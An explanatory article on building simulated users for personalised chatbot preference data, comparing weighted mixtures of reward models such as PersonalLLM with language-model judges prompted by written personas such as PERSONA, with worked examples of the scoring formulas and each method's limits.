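# Reward-model mixtures and written personas as simulated users for preference data

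## What are simulated preference users, and why are they built?

A simulated preference user, or simulated user, is a program that states preferences between AI responses in place of a person. Researchers use these programs to develop and test chatbots that adapt to individual people. The program picks one of two answers to the same question, and the chatbot has to work out what the user likes from a few such choices. Researchers commonly build a simulated user either by adding up the scores of existing automatic graders, with different weights for each user, or by giving a language model a written description of a person and asking which answer that person would choose.

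Developers need simulated users because of how they usually train chatbots. They collect comparisons from many annotators, merge them by majority vote or a similar rule, and train the chatbot to match the result. As Dong, Hu and colleagues point out in *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), this assumes that everyone wants the same thing. The assumption is harmless for a question about the boiling point of water, but not for "What to try in Italy?", an example from *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024). Pizza in Naples and the history of the Colosseum are both good answers, and a chatbot trained to favour one will keep disappointing people who wanted the other.

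*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines r(x, y, u) as user u's satisfaction with response y to prompt x. A personalised chatbot should give each user the responses with the highest r, but one person's interactions are often too few to learn r from. A common remedy is to also use data from other people with similar tastes, which requires a population of users, each with a record of choices.

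### Why not ask real people?

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records the preferences of real people. In late 2023, 1,500 participants from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then typed an opening message and saw up to four replies from different models. They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it from participants so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The dataset contains 68,371 rated responses, each linked to the rater's profile.

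The participants disagreed about which replies were best. In the United States sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of giving a participant's favourite reply among those on offer. Preferences differed even when people had typed almost the same question. One cluster of near-identical prompts, "Does God exist?", came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

PRISM averages about five conversations and 46 ratings per person, and Dong and colleagues consider it too small for modelling individual raters. The sample also leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

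A more basic obstacle is that the ratings apply only to the sentences those 21 models wrote in 2023. A chatbot trained with a new method writes new sentences, which nobody has rated. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) give this as their reason for simulating people in *PERSONA*, a collection of simulated people with written profiles. With real respondents, they write, new models "cannot be evaluated in the same setting".

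Going back to the same people is possible but slow. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later, at £12 an hour for sessions that lasted 52 minutes on average. Comparing four models once therefore cost about £5,500 in wages, and a method under development can easily go through dozens of versions. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated crowdworkers with prompted language models for six dollars per 1,000 comparisons, about a fiftieth of the human price. Zollo and colleagues accept that human feedback is the gold standard, but call it "impractical or even impossible" to collect throughout development.

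### From choices to scores

All this work uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one a user prefers. For example, the Naples answer and the Colosseum answer, labeled with the user's choice, form one pair.

A reward model is a model trained on many such comparisons, made by people or by another AI, that gives a response a single score. It is usually a language model with its last layer changed, so that it puts out one number instead of the next word. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

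P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If a reward model gives Naples 2.0 and the Colosseum 1.0, the formula yields 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will pick Naples about 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of three points would give 95%. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would also give 73%.

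During training, the developer adjusts the model's scores so that the formula gives a higher probability to the choice a rater actually made. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for that choice. In the example, it is 0.31 if the rater chose Naples and 1.31 if the rater chose the Colosseum, so a less expected choice changes the scores more.

The gap between two reward-model scores doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or are each unsure, and that difference matters for personalisation. Suppose 100 people compare the two answers and 73 choose Naples. A reward model trained on their pooled choices will learn a gap of about one point. The gap will be the same whether all 100 people are wavering, each with a 73% leaning to Naples, or 73 of them care only about food and the other 27 only about ruins. A personalised chatbot would greatly benefit the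 crowd split between food and ruins, but would hardly help the crowd in which everyone is wavering.

### Language models as judges

A developer can also use a language-model judge, which doesn't require training a model. The judge is a language model prompted with instructions for judging, a question and two responses, and it replies with the response it judges better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of this approach in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4, then the strongest judge, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

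They also found biases that human preferences don't explain. When shown two very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and the other judges were less consistent. When the experimenters padded a list by adding reworded copies of its items, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. Judges have improved since 2023, but careful researchers still present each pair in both orders.

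The standard instructions tell such a judge to be impartial and as objective as possible. This suits comparisons between chatbots but not personalisation, because an impartial judge gives the same verdict for every user, just as a single reward model does. To simulate many users with either tool, a researcher has to vary something in its setup.

### Two ways to make a user

In a reward-model mixture, each simulated user is defined by a list of weights. The researcher has several existing reward models (the base reward models) score both the Naples answer and the Colosseum answer. A user's score for each answer is the weighted sum of these scores, and the user picks the answer with the higher total. The weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, form the user's weight vector. If one base reward model scores the Naples answer higher and another the Colosseum answer, a user who puts most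 weight on the first model will pick the Naples answer, and a user with the weights reversed may well pick the Colosseum answer. These users have no written descriptions. Zollo and colleagues, who built PersonalLLM this way, say they offer a demanding place to test methods, not a high-fidelity picture of human behaviour.

A persona judge is a language model that chooses between answers based on a written description of a user. The researcher puts a profile in the model's prompt, say of a retired history teacher who travels alone and dislikes queues, and asks which of the two answers this person would prefer. The model will probably choose the Colosseum, though the queues there might count against it. Profiles range from one line to a long life story. In TutorDuel, a benchmark from *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026),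 the profiles describe students and the judge chooses between tutors' answers. The judge makes each comparison 16 times, four for each combination of two answer orders and two ways of labelling the answers, and the 16 choices together give a probability.

Two TutorDuel authors also read the profiles and judged 204 of the same comparisons. The judge agreed with one author on 74.0% of them and with the other on 73.0%, while the two authors agreed with each other on 69.6%. This suggests that the judge reads a profile about as well as a careful human reader does. No students took part, so the result doesn't show whether a student who fits the description would have chosen the same way.

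In a closely related method, *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives the language model examples of one real evaluator's earlier judgments instead of a description, and has it predict that evaluator's next judgment. This requires data from the person, which is in short supply.

### What to ask of a simulated user

The two methods can be compared on three criteria. Heterogeneity is how much users' preferences differ within a population. Realism is how closely the simulated preferences match those of real people, either individually or as a population. Controllability is how well a researcher can set and know a simulated user's preferences.

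Simulated users can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, five users who choose by tossing a coin will disagree on 15 out of 16 pairs on average, so they look very heterogeneous, but they don't resemble real people. Asking them the same question twice would reveal this, because they would contradict themselves half the time. Real people also contradict themselves, but less often, while a user made from a fixed formula never does. Dong and colleagues warn that such perfect consistency may not carry over to real applications.

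Making simulated annotators more realistic in one respect can make them less realistic in another. Dubois and colleagues found that a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of human annotators about as often as another human did (65% against 66%). But its labels varied far less than human labels, scoring 0.10 on their measure of variability against 0.35 for humans. So they pooled 13 differently prompted annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. This raised variability to 0.43, closer to the human figure, but lowered agreement with humans on individual pairs. Chatbots trained on these noisier labels also did worse with human evaluators than chatbots trained on the more consistent ones.

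### The measures

A contested pair is a preference pair on which at least one user disagrees with the others. Dong and colleagues measured the share of contested pairs in several datasets. It was 49% in a set of Reddit summaries judged by five real annotators, and 100% in P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset whose designers gave the users opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. The P-SOUPS designers knew exactly what each user wanted, which made the dataset highly controllable, but real people do not disagree about everything. The share also depends on the number of users, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who disagrees.

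Majority-vote accuracy is how often one user's choices match the choice of most users. The Reddit annotators scored between 81% and 87%, which leaves little room for personalisation. Dong and colleagues call anyone below 50% a minority user because they expect guessing to score 50%. That threshold is too low for a small group, where each user's own vote counts towards the majority. For example, one of the five coin-tossers above would score 69%.

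Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. If two judges agree on 80% of pairs and each picks the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. If each instead picks the longer answer 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to 82%, and the same 80% observed agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero. Raw agreement can therefore make a judge look better than it is when one kind of answer nearly always wins.

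Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs of items that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If a person ranks four chatbots A, B, C, D and a simulated user ranks them B, A, C, D, five of the six pairs match, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0.

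A simulated user can't reasonably be expected to reach a tau of 1, because people's own judgments are not perfectly consistent. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, returning participants rated and ranked the same four chatbots in the same session, and the order implied by their ratings matched their rankings with an average tau of only 0.57.

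## How can a weighted sum of reward models stand in for a person?

PersonalLLM consists of a large table of scores and a rule for creating simulated users from it. Each row holds one response to one prompt, and each of the ten columns holds one base reward model's scores. Each user is a vector of ten weights, one for each column.

### Building the table

Zollo and colleagues started with 37,919 prompts from public collections. They dropped prompts longer than 2,400 characters, because most reward models accept only a limited amount of text, and drew 10,402 of the rest at random. About 78% of these come from two sets of requests for help published by Anthropic, so most are everyday questions. Because length was the only filter, some are just questions about who did something or when.

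Eight of the strongest chatbots of 2024 then answered every prompt in up to 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Command R+, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. Zollo and colleagues wanted all the responses to be good, so that a choice between them would depend on taste. In most earlier preference data, one response is plainly worse. Their example is a reply to "What to try in Italy?" that recommends the Great Wall of China and adds that the traveller is probably too weak to climb it. Nearly everyone would reject that reply, so researchers can't learn about an individual's taste from a comparison that includes it.

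Finally, ten openly available reward models scored all 83,216 responses. Zollo and colleagues picked models that did well on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Some reward models score the same response slightly differently when they process several at once, so the team scored one response at a time. They set aside 1,000 prompts for testing and left 9,402 for training.

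Once the table exists, simulating a new user takes ten multiplications per response. This matters because Zollo and colleagues wanted to imitate search engines and recommender systems, which learn about a new user from the records of many earlier ones. In one of their experiments, a chatbot serves 1,000 new users with the help of a database of 10,000 simulated users, each with 50 recorded choices. They also wanted the simulated users to have tastes more complex than a preference for short answers, without defining them by race or gender. They avoided GPT-4 as a judge because it is expensive and its behaviour changes over time, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

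The method depends on Zollo and colleagues' hypothesis that reward models disagree when all the responses are good. Developers usually train these models on pairs in which one response is clearly better, and different models may well agree on such pairs. When all the responses were good, the models did disagree, and more than a set of written personas did.

PersonalLLM doesn't claim that its simulated users are faithful copies of people, so it justifies its approach by comparison with ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that includes telling apart 120 breeds of dog. Few people need a program that does this, but methods that improved on ImageNet also improved on practical tasks. The comparison explains what PersonalLLM is for, but it is only an analogy. It also leaves out a difference in the data, since ImageNet used photographs of real dogs and PersonalLLM's users are simulated.

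### One user, one choice

In symbols, user i's score for response y to prompt x is

R_i(x, y) = Σ_b w_{i,b} · RM_b(x, y)

where RM_b(x, y) is the score from base reward model b, and w_{i,b} is the weight that user i places on that model. The user's favourite among the eight responses is the one with the highest total.

Suppose there are only three base models and two responses, the Naples answer and the Colosseum answer. The first model scores Naples 2 points higher than the Colosseum. The other two each score Naples 0.5 points lower. A user with equal weights has a total gap of (2 − 0.5 − 0.5)/3, or about +0.33, and chooses Naples. A user with weights of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 has a gap of 0.2 − 0.225 − 0.225 = −0.25, and chooses the Colosseum. A user switches to the Colosseum when the weight on the first model falls below 0.2.

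Suppose the first model's scores were all ten times larger. The model would still rank every set of responses in the same order, but its gap on this pair would be 20 points instead of 2. The second user's total would be 2 − 0.225 − 0.225 = +1.55, so this user would choose Naples instead. To choose the Colosseum, a user would now need a weight below 0.024 on the first model.

Reward models can easily differ in scale. A model trained on comparisons with obvious winners will learn wider gaps between scores than one trained on close comparisons. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't affect the choice, because only the gaps count, but a difference in spread changes the gaps. Suppose one model's typical gap is 1 point and another's is 10, and a simulated user puts 90% of the weight on the first and 10% on the second. The first then contributes 0.9 points and the second 1.0, so the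 second has more influence on the choice despite its smaller weight.

The usual remedy is to standardise the scores by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation before mixing them. Zollo and colleagues' formula includes no such step, and their paper doesn't mention one. Later work repeats the formula as a plain weighted sum. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test a method that learns users' weights from their choices, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses it to make 2,000 simulated users. Anyone using the dataset should first compute the spread of each model's scores. If the spreads differ widely, a weight of 0.3 has a different effect for each model, and the weights are a poor guide to what drives a user's choices.

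### Drawing the weights

To make a population of simulated users, a researcher draws weight vectors at random. Zollo and colleagues draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. They describe it as a simple starting point among many valid choices.

A program can draw a user's ten weights from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution in two steps. It draws ten independent positive numbers from a gamma distribution whose shape is α, the concentration, then divides each by their sum. When α is large, every weight is close to 0.1, so all users are nearly alike. When α is 1, every possible list of weights is equally likely. When α is far below 1, the ten numbers differ by many powers of ten, so one base model gets nearly all of a user's weight. For any α, each base model's weight averages 0.1 across the population, so the population as a whole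 favours none of them.

The effective number of base models measures how many models a user really draws on. For one user, it is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. A user with all the weight on one model has an effective number of 1, and a user with equal weights on four models has 1/(4 × 0.25²) = 4. In a Dirichlet distribution over ten models, the square of any one weight averages (α + 1) / (10(10α + 1)). Adding up ten of these gives (α + 1)/(10α + 1), and the inverse is

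effective number = (10α + 1) / (α + 1)

This is the inverse of an average, so it is a little lower than the average of the users' own effective numbers. A more direct measure is the share of users with over 90% of their weight on a single model. Each weight follows a Beta(α, 9α) distribution. A user can have at most one weight above 90%, so the share is ten times the probability that a given weight exceeds 90%.

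| α | Effective number of base models | Users with over 90% of their weight on one model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 82% |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 1 | 5.5 | almost none |

Zollo and colleagues analysed populations at α = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and chose 0.05 for their personalisation experiments. Bose and colleagues used 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, which they label "very diverse", "moderately diverse" and "near uniform". The last label is misleading. At α = 0.1, the squared weights sum to 0.55 on average. A user's largest weight can't be smaller than that sum, so it also averages at least 0.55, while a uniform user would have a weight of 0.1 on every reward model.

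### A thousand users, ten types

As α approaches 0, each user becomes a copy of one base model, with every base model equally likely to be copied. Suppose that, among the eight responses about Italy, four base models score the Naples answer highest, three the Colosseum and three a day of shopping in Milan. The votes of 1,000 users will then split about 40%, 30% and 30%, give or take a point or two. Vote shares on every other prompt will also lie close to multiples of one tenth. Zollo and colleagues saw their users cluster tightly around the base models at α = 0.01.

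A thousand users at this setting are therefore close to ten types with about a hundred copies each, which makes personalisation easier than it would be for a thousand distinct users. A chatbot that has learned the ten types only needs to find out which one a new user belongs to, and four perfectly chosen comparisons could distinguish up to sixteen types. A new simulated user will also nearly always closely resemble some earlier users, which a real newcomer might not.

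Raising α produces more users who blend several models, but it also makes users more alike, since every weight moves towards 0.1. No setting of α can produce a thousand sharply different tastes from this distribution. The intermediate value of 0.05 is a reasonable compromise, although more than a third of users still have over 90% of their weight on one model.

Bose and colleagues trained a single reward model on the pooled choices of 1,000 users and tested it on new prompts. The model had no information about who was choosing, so it could learn only what the users shared. It predicted 86.4% of choices correctly at α = 0.001, 87.5% at 0.01 and 93.2% at 0.1. Since it was this accurate even when nearly every user was a copy of one of the ten base models, those base models agree on most of the pairs in the test.

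How Bose and colleagues built the pairs probably accounts for some of this agreement. For each prompt, they paired the user's highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Eight responses form 28 possible pairs, and this rule picks the one on which the user's preference is strongest. If one response is clearly the weakest of the eight, many users will reject it, and a single reward model will easily learn to score it low. Pairs from the middle of the ranking would be a harder test. Zollo and colleagues also used the highest and lowest responses for their users' recorded choices, as did *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization*, so results on PersonalLLM mostly concern pairs with the widest gap in score.

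A method can do well on average but badly on one of the ten types. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, drew 100 users at α = 0.001 and computed a support rate for each by counting how many of the other 99 users would make the same choice on each pair in the user's record, then averaging over the pairs. They called the 15 users with the lowest support rates the minority. A standard reward model predicted 87.9% of the majority's choices but only 56.7% of the minority's, where guessing would give 50%.

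Zhao and colleagues present this as a problem for people with rare preferences. Their explanation, that common preferences dominate training because they supply more of the data, is plausible. But at α = 0.001 about ten users copy each base model, so most of the 15 minority users are probably copies of one or two reward models. The accuracy gap may therefore depend heavily on the quirks of those models.

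### What the users like

We can't tell what a user likes to read from a weight of 0.6 on a reward model named RM-Gemma-7B. To find out, Zollo and colleagues drew 1,000 simulated users at α = 0.05 and collected each user's most and least preferred responses to every test prompt. For each user, they then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts from measurable features whether a response is a favourite or a reject. A positive coefficient means the feature tends to appear in that user's favourites.

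Most users preferred responses with educational value and disliked very formal ones, though to different degrees. They did not uniformly like long answers or bullet points. This is reassuring because people often worry that reward models mainly reward length, which would give the whole population the same crude preference.

The simulated users also disagreed more on prompts that contained words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on prompts that began with "who", "when" or "where". Real people would probably show the same pattern. This variation is also useful for training a chatbot, which has to learn when a question calls for personalisation.

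### What no mixture can prefer

Some preferences can't be produced by any weight vector. Suppose all ten base models score the Naples answer above the Colosseum answer. A user's total gap is the weighted sum of ten positive gaps. No weight is negative and at least one is above zero, so the total is positive and every user chooses Naples, whatever the value of α. However many users the researcher draws, none will represent a traveller who came to Italy for the ruins. If even one base model scores the Colosseum higher, a user with enough weight on that model will choose it. Simulated users can therefore disagree about a pair exactly when the base models do.

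*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this limit matters in practice. The researchers used PersonalLLM's ten reward models as ten users, without mixing them, and paired the first two of the eight responses to each prompt. The models tended to agree so much that telling them apart might have been unnecessary, so the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority.

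Barreto and colleagues explain the agreement by how developers train reward models. Each model reflects the average of many people's choices, so one trained on the earlier crowd of 100 would favor the preferences of the 73 food-lovers over those of the 27 ruin-lovers. Reward models trained on similar crowds will learn similar averages, and mixing them can't recover the minority's preferences. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the real people behind these models would differ more than the models do.

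The ten models are also not independent samples of human taste. Three come from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that collected conversations and ratings. A single account uploaded another three, two built on Google's Gemma and one on Mistral. Models from the same developer probably share training data and methods, so the population probably has fewer than ten distinct sources of opinion.

A weighted sum of reward models can rank a compromise first only if the base models already score it highly enough. Suppose two base models score three answers, which are Naples, the Colosseum, and an itinerary that combines a morning at the Colosseum with an afternoon of pizza. The first model gives Naples 10 points and the Colosseum 0, the second gives them 0 and 10, and both give the itinerary 4. A user with weight w on the first model then scores Naples at 10w, the Colosseum at 10(1 − w) and the itinerary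 at 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no simulated user ranks the itinerary first, although many real travellers would choose it. If both models gave the itinerary 6 points instead, it would rank first for every user with w between 0.4 and 0.6.

Barreto and colleagues note that LoRe, Bose and colleagues' method, requires weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which slightly restricts what it can express. PersonalLLM's users follow the same rule. Fixing the sum at one doesn't affect a user's choices, because doubling all the weights doubles every total and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ban on negative weights does affect them, because it prevents a user from disliking what a base model rewards.

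In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues defined 13 simple features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and built users who each liked or disliked every feature. This gives 8,192 possible users, each with an exact opposite. Allowing dislikes makes sense for a feature like length, because some people want long answers and others want short ones, but it makes less sense for a reward model trained to recognise good answers. A user with negative weights on all ten reward models would mostly prefer the answers that people find worst.

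The last limit is that a mixture applies the same weights to every topic. Its ten weights sum to one, so only nine can be chosen freely, and those nine numbers determine the simulated user's choice on all 291,256 pairs in the dataset, from poems to medical advice. A real person may want blunt comments on code but gentle ones on a letter of condolence. A mixture can imitate this only if some of its base models happen to score code and condolences that way.

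This rigidity is convenient for someone developing a personalisation method, because every choice a user makes carries information about all the others. It also favours methods that assume the same structure. LoRe represents each person as a set of non-negative weights, summing to one, over a small number of learned scoring functions, and PersonalLLM's users are also weighted sums of this kind. At α = 0.001, after seeing nine choices from each new user, LoRe correctly predicted 93.3% of their later choices, against 86.4% for the single reward model. Part of that lead probably comes from the structure that LoRe shares with the simulation.

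### The cost model among the ten

One of the ten base models, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, was built to measure harm rather than quality. PKU-Alignment, a group at Peking University, built it for the method in *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains a chatbot with a reward model that scores how helpful a response is and a separate cost model that scores how harmful it is.

The developers trained the cost model with the Bradley-Terry formula, but reversed the direction so that the more harmful of two responses gets the higher score. Annotators also labelled each response as safe or unsafe. To use these labels, the developers imagined an extra response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and fixed its score at zero. Training pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

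A researcher could easily miss that this model gives higher scores to more harmful replies. The model card, PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, describes it as a "preference model" that can help make a chatbot safer, but doesn't define a high score. The only clue is a code example in which the reply "Hello! How can I help you today?" scores −10.75. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that greeting has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being judged more harmful than a reply scoring 0, the border between harmless and harmful.

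Zollo and colleagues define higher scores as better for every base model, and their paper doesn't mention reversing the sign of the cost model's scores. If they used those scores unchanged, a user with most of their weight on the cost model would prefer whichever response it rates as more harmful. At α = 0.01, about 82 users in every thousand would have more than 90% of their weight on it. If Zollo and colleagues did reverse the sign, these users would be very cautious readers, which is a believable kind of person.

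Even with the wrong sign, these users would rarely choose anything dangerous, because all eight responses come from chatbots with safety training. Their choices would depend on how the cost model ranks harmless answers, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that it ranks them badly. When both responses in a training pair are harmless, the model must still learn to give one of them a higher cost. It also reacts to words such as "dangerous" and "lock picking" in responses that aren't harmful. Fixing the border at zero should limit the first problem, because training pushes both harmless responses below it. Yet the paper lists safe responses that the cost model scored as unsafe. These examples may not be typical, since the paper proposes a rival cost model. But sensitivity to alarming words would matter in PersonalLLM, because a user with the wrong sign might simply prefer answers that contain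 them.

The sign also affects how much the population seems to disagree. Suppose the nine other models prefer response 1, and the cost model gives response 1 the lower cost. With the sign reversed, all ten models agree, so no user can prefer response 2. With the raw scores, the cost model favors response 2, so users can disagree. If the better responses in the dataset also tend to be safer, the raw scores will make users look more varied than the underlying human judgments were. The raw scores could also produce a small group whose choices few others share. Zhao and colleagues singled out a minority like this, but they don't report which base models those users follow.

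A researcher can test for this by multiplying the cost model's column in the published table by −1, drawing the same users again and seeing whether the results change. If they do, the researcher can safely drop the column and still have nine base models to mix.

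## How can a written profile make a language model judge as someone else?

A persona judge has no weight vector, so the profile in its prompt has to supply everything specific to the user.

*EpiPersona* (2026), which presents a method for predicting individual preferences, includes a typical prompt. The model receives a user's preference profile, a conversation and two possible responses. It must judge which response this user is more likely to prefer and reply with a brief explanation and the word "First" or "Second". A similar prompt in *P-GenRM* (2026) combines the user's self-description with responses the user preferred in the past.

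A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, given all the text before it. The profile is part of that text, so changing it changes the probabilities of "First" and "Second". Nobody trains the model on the choices of retired history teachers, but a profile of one makes it more likely to choose the Colosseum because, in its training text, history teachers often care about ruins. A dislike of queues makes that choice less likely because the same text links queues with the Colosseum.

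Unlike a reward-model mixture, a persona judge can therefore choose a compromise that no reward model scores highly, and its tastes can change with the topic. But its preferences may not form a ranking. It compares only two responses at a time, so it could choose Naples over the Colosseum, the Colosseum over Milan, and Milan over Naples. A mixture's preferences always form a ranking because it gives every response a score.

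In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models read profiles. They expanded the profiles of 20 real users into 1,700 invented ones, and had models write answers that suited a given profile to different degrees. Nine annotators then picked the answer in each pair that fitted the profile better and was more helpful. GPT-4.1, the most accurate model in the test, agreed with the annotators' majority on 80% of 8,298 pairs. It scored about 90% when one answer was generic or plainly didn't fit the profile, but about 70% when the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than ordinary chat models.

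### What the profile leaves out

No profile covers every question. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated user whose profile doesn't mention diet. This user might prefer vegan cake recipes in one pair and a list of steakhouses for a date in another.

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue that such contradictions are not model errors, because a few traits fit many different people, including both vegans and steak-eaters, and each run of the model can produce a different one. They advise writing any new trait into the profile before asking the next question.

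Singh and colleagues automated a repair of this kind. They showed GPT-4o a profile and a series of preference pairs. If the profile made clear which response the person would prefer, GPT-4o labelled the pair. Otherwise, it picked a response at random and added a detail to the profile so that a later judge would pick the same one. The researchers then relabelled all the pairs using the finished profile.

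To measure the effect, they asked for ten verdicts on each pair and computed the entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts agree and 0.69 when they split evenly. The repair cut the entropy from 0.64, which corresponds to a split of about two to one, to 0.13, or about 97 to 3. The repaired users are much more consistent, but some of their tastes are the result of chance. A researcher who wanted a realistic share of vegans would have to set that share separately.

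Gaps in the profiles can also make simulated users too similar. If the language model has a strong default, it will give the same verdict for every persona whose profile doesn't bear on the question. Those users will agree only because one model is answering for all of them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) warn in *DeepPersona* that models tend to fill in missing details with the habits of the majority culture and too much optimism.

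Some researchers prefer to leave the gaps visible. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes a tool that turns survey answers or public posts into a structured profile and leaves a field blank unless the source supports an entry. But the judge still has to choose between the cake and the steakhouse, so it makes its own assumption about what is missing, which is harder to spot in a verdict than in a profile.

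### The people in PERSONA

Castricato and colleagues filled many of these gaps in advance when they built the 1,586 profiles in PERSONA. They started from the American Community Survey, for which the US Census Bureau publishes individual people's answers as well as totals. The individual answers show which traits occur together in the same person, such as being over 70 and earning more than $150,000, whereas the published totals usually count people with each trait separately.

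The researchers used GPT-4 to check the resulting demographic profiles for contradictions, such as a child with a salary of several hundred thousand dollars, and discarded about 8.5% of the profiles. This step may also have removed some unusual but realistic profiles, since it relied on GPT-4 to identify contradictions.

The researchers then added scores for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), drawn from the frequencies in a standard questionnaire, and core values, quirks and mannerisms from a list they had compiled by hand. Finally, GPT-4 wrote the open-ended parts, such as the person's lifestyle. A full profile has 33 fields, though some stay empty.

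One published example is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, with an income of $178,900. She is a liberal Democrat who loves gardening and often gestures as she speaks. Another is a ten-year-old girl who hums while concentrating and whose political views are listed as "Too young to have political views".

Despite that entry, the girl may still be given political questions. Castricato and colleagues took their questions from PRISM, keeping 3,868 of its 8,011 opening messages, mainly those GPT-4 classed as controversial. They matched questions to personas at random so that a chatbot couldn't learn to associate a topic with the group that asks about it most. The girl may therefore have to choose between two answers about an election, and the judge then has to invent an opinion for her.

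### The pairs in PERSONA

For each persona and question, GPT-4 first wrote an answer without seeing the profile. It then received the profile, criticised the answer from that person's point of view and rewrote it to suit them. Castricato and colleagues labelled the rewrite as preferred without asking a judge. When they later had GPT-4 choose between the two answers as the persona, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. Each persona has 200 pairs of original and rewritten answers, for a total of 317,200.

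The 96% is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 wrote both answers and then judged them. It mainly shows that GPT-4 can pick out the answer it wrote to suit a given persona. A separate study in which people played the same personas is a better test.

The researchers also told GPT-4 in the prompt that every persona, whatever their personality, likes short answers and will hate long ones, and they required each rewrite to be shorter than the original. They probably wanted to stop GPT-4 from padding its rewrites. But if GPT-4 obeyed, the shorter answer wins in nearly every pair, and a chatbot can match the labels just by being brief.

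Anyone using the dataset can check this by counting how often the shorter answer is labeled "preferred". They can also swap the profiles. If the judge also picks the answer rewritten for the retired manager when playing the ten-year-old, the label reflects brevity or general quality more than the manager's taste.

PERSONA's users are also hard to compare because each persona chooses between a generic answer and one written for that persona alone, whereas every user in PersonalLLM judges the same eight responses. Suppose a food lover and a history teacher both ask PERSONA's model what to try in Italy. Both get a generic list, along with a short answer about Neapolitan pizza for the food lover and one about ruins for the teacher. Both labels favour the answer written for the persona, so the two users' data differ only in the texts.

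They would also rarely get the same question. Each persona has 200 questions, 150 drawn from a set of 3,000 and 50 from another set of 868, so two personas share only about ten on average. To find out whether the food lover and the teacher disagree, a researcher has to show both the same two answers.

Singh and colleagues generated varied answers first, then had the simulated users choose among them. For each question, a model listed several points of view and answered from each one. For a question about learning to cook a good meal, these included watching videos, using a recipe book and taking a class. Ten answers sampled from one small model had an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical in meaning. Using points of view and several models lowered the average to 0.71. This variety is essential for a persona judge because even the most detailed profile can't affect a choice between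 two nearly identical answers.

### From one line to a life story

Here is one invented woman at three levels of detail, starting with a single line:

> A retired history teacher who likes to travel.

As a list of attributes, she might look like this:

> Age: 68. Home: Leeds. Household: lives alone. Income: £24,000. Extraversion: low. Travels: by train, out of season. Dislikes: queues, tour groups. Diet: no restrictions.

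And this could be part of her life story:

> I taught history for 31 years and must have taken a dozen school parties round the Colosseum. Someone always fainted in the queue. Since Martin died I go back to Italy on my own, and what I look forward to is a table by the window and a whole pizza to myself.

A judge given only the first line will probably choose the Colosseum answer for her. The list makes that choice less certain, because she dislikes queues. The life story makes the Naples answer look better, although the one-line description is still true.

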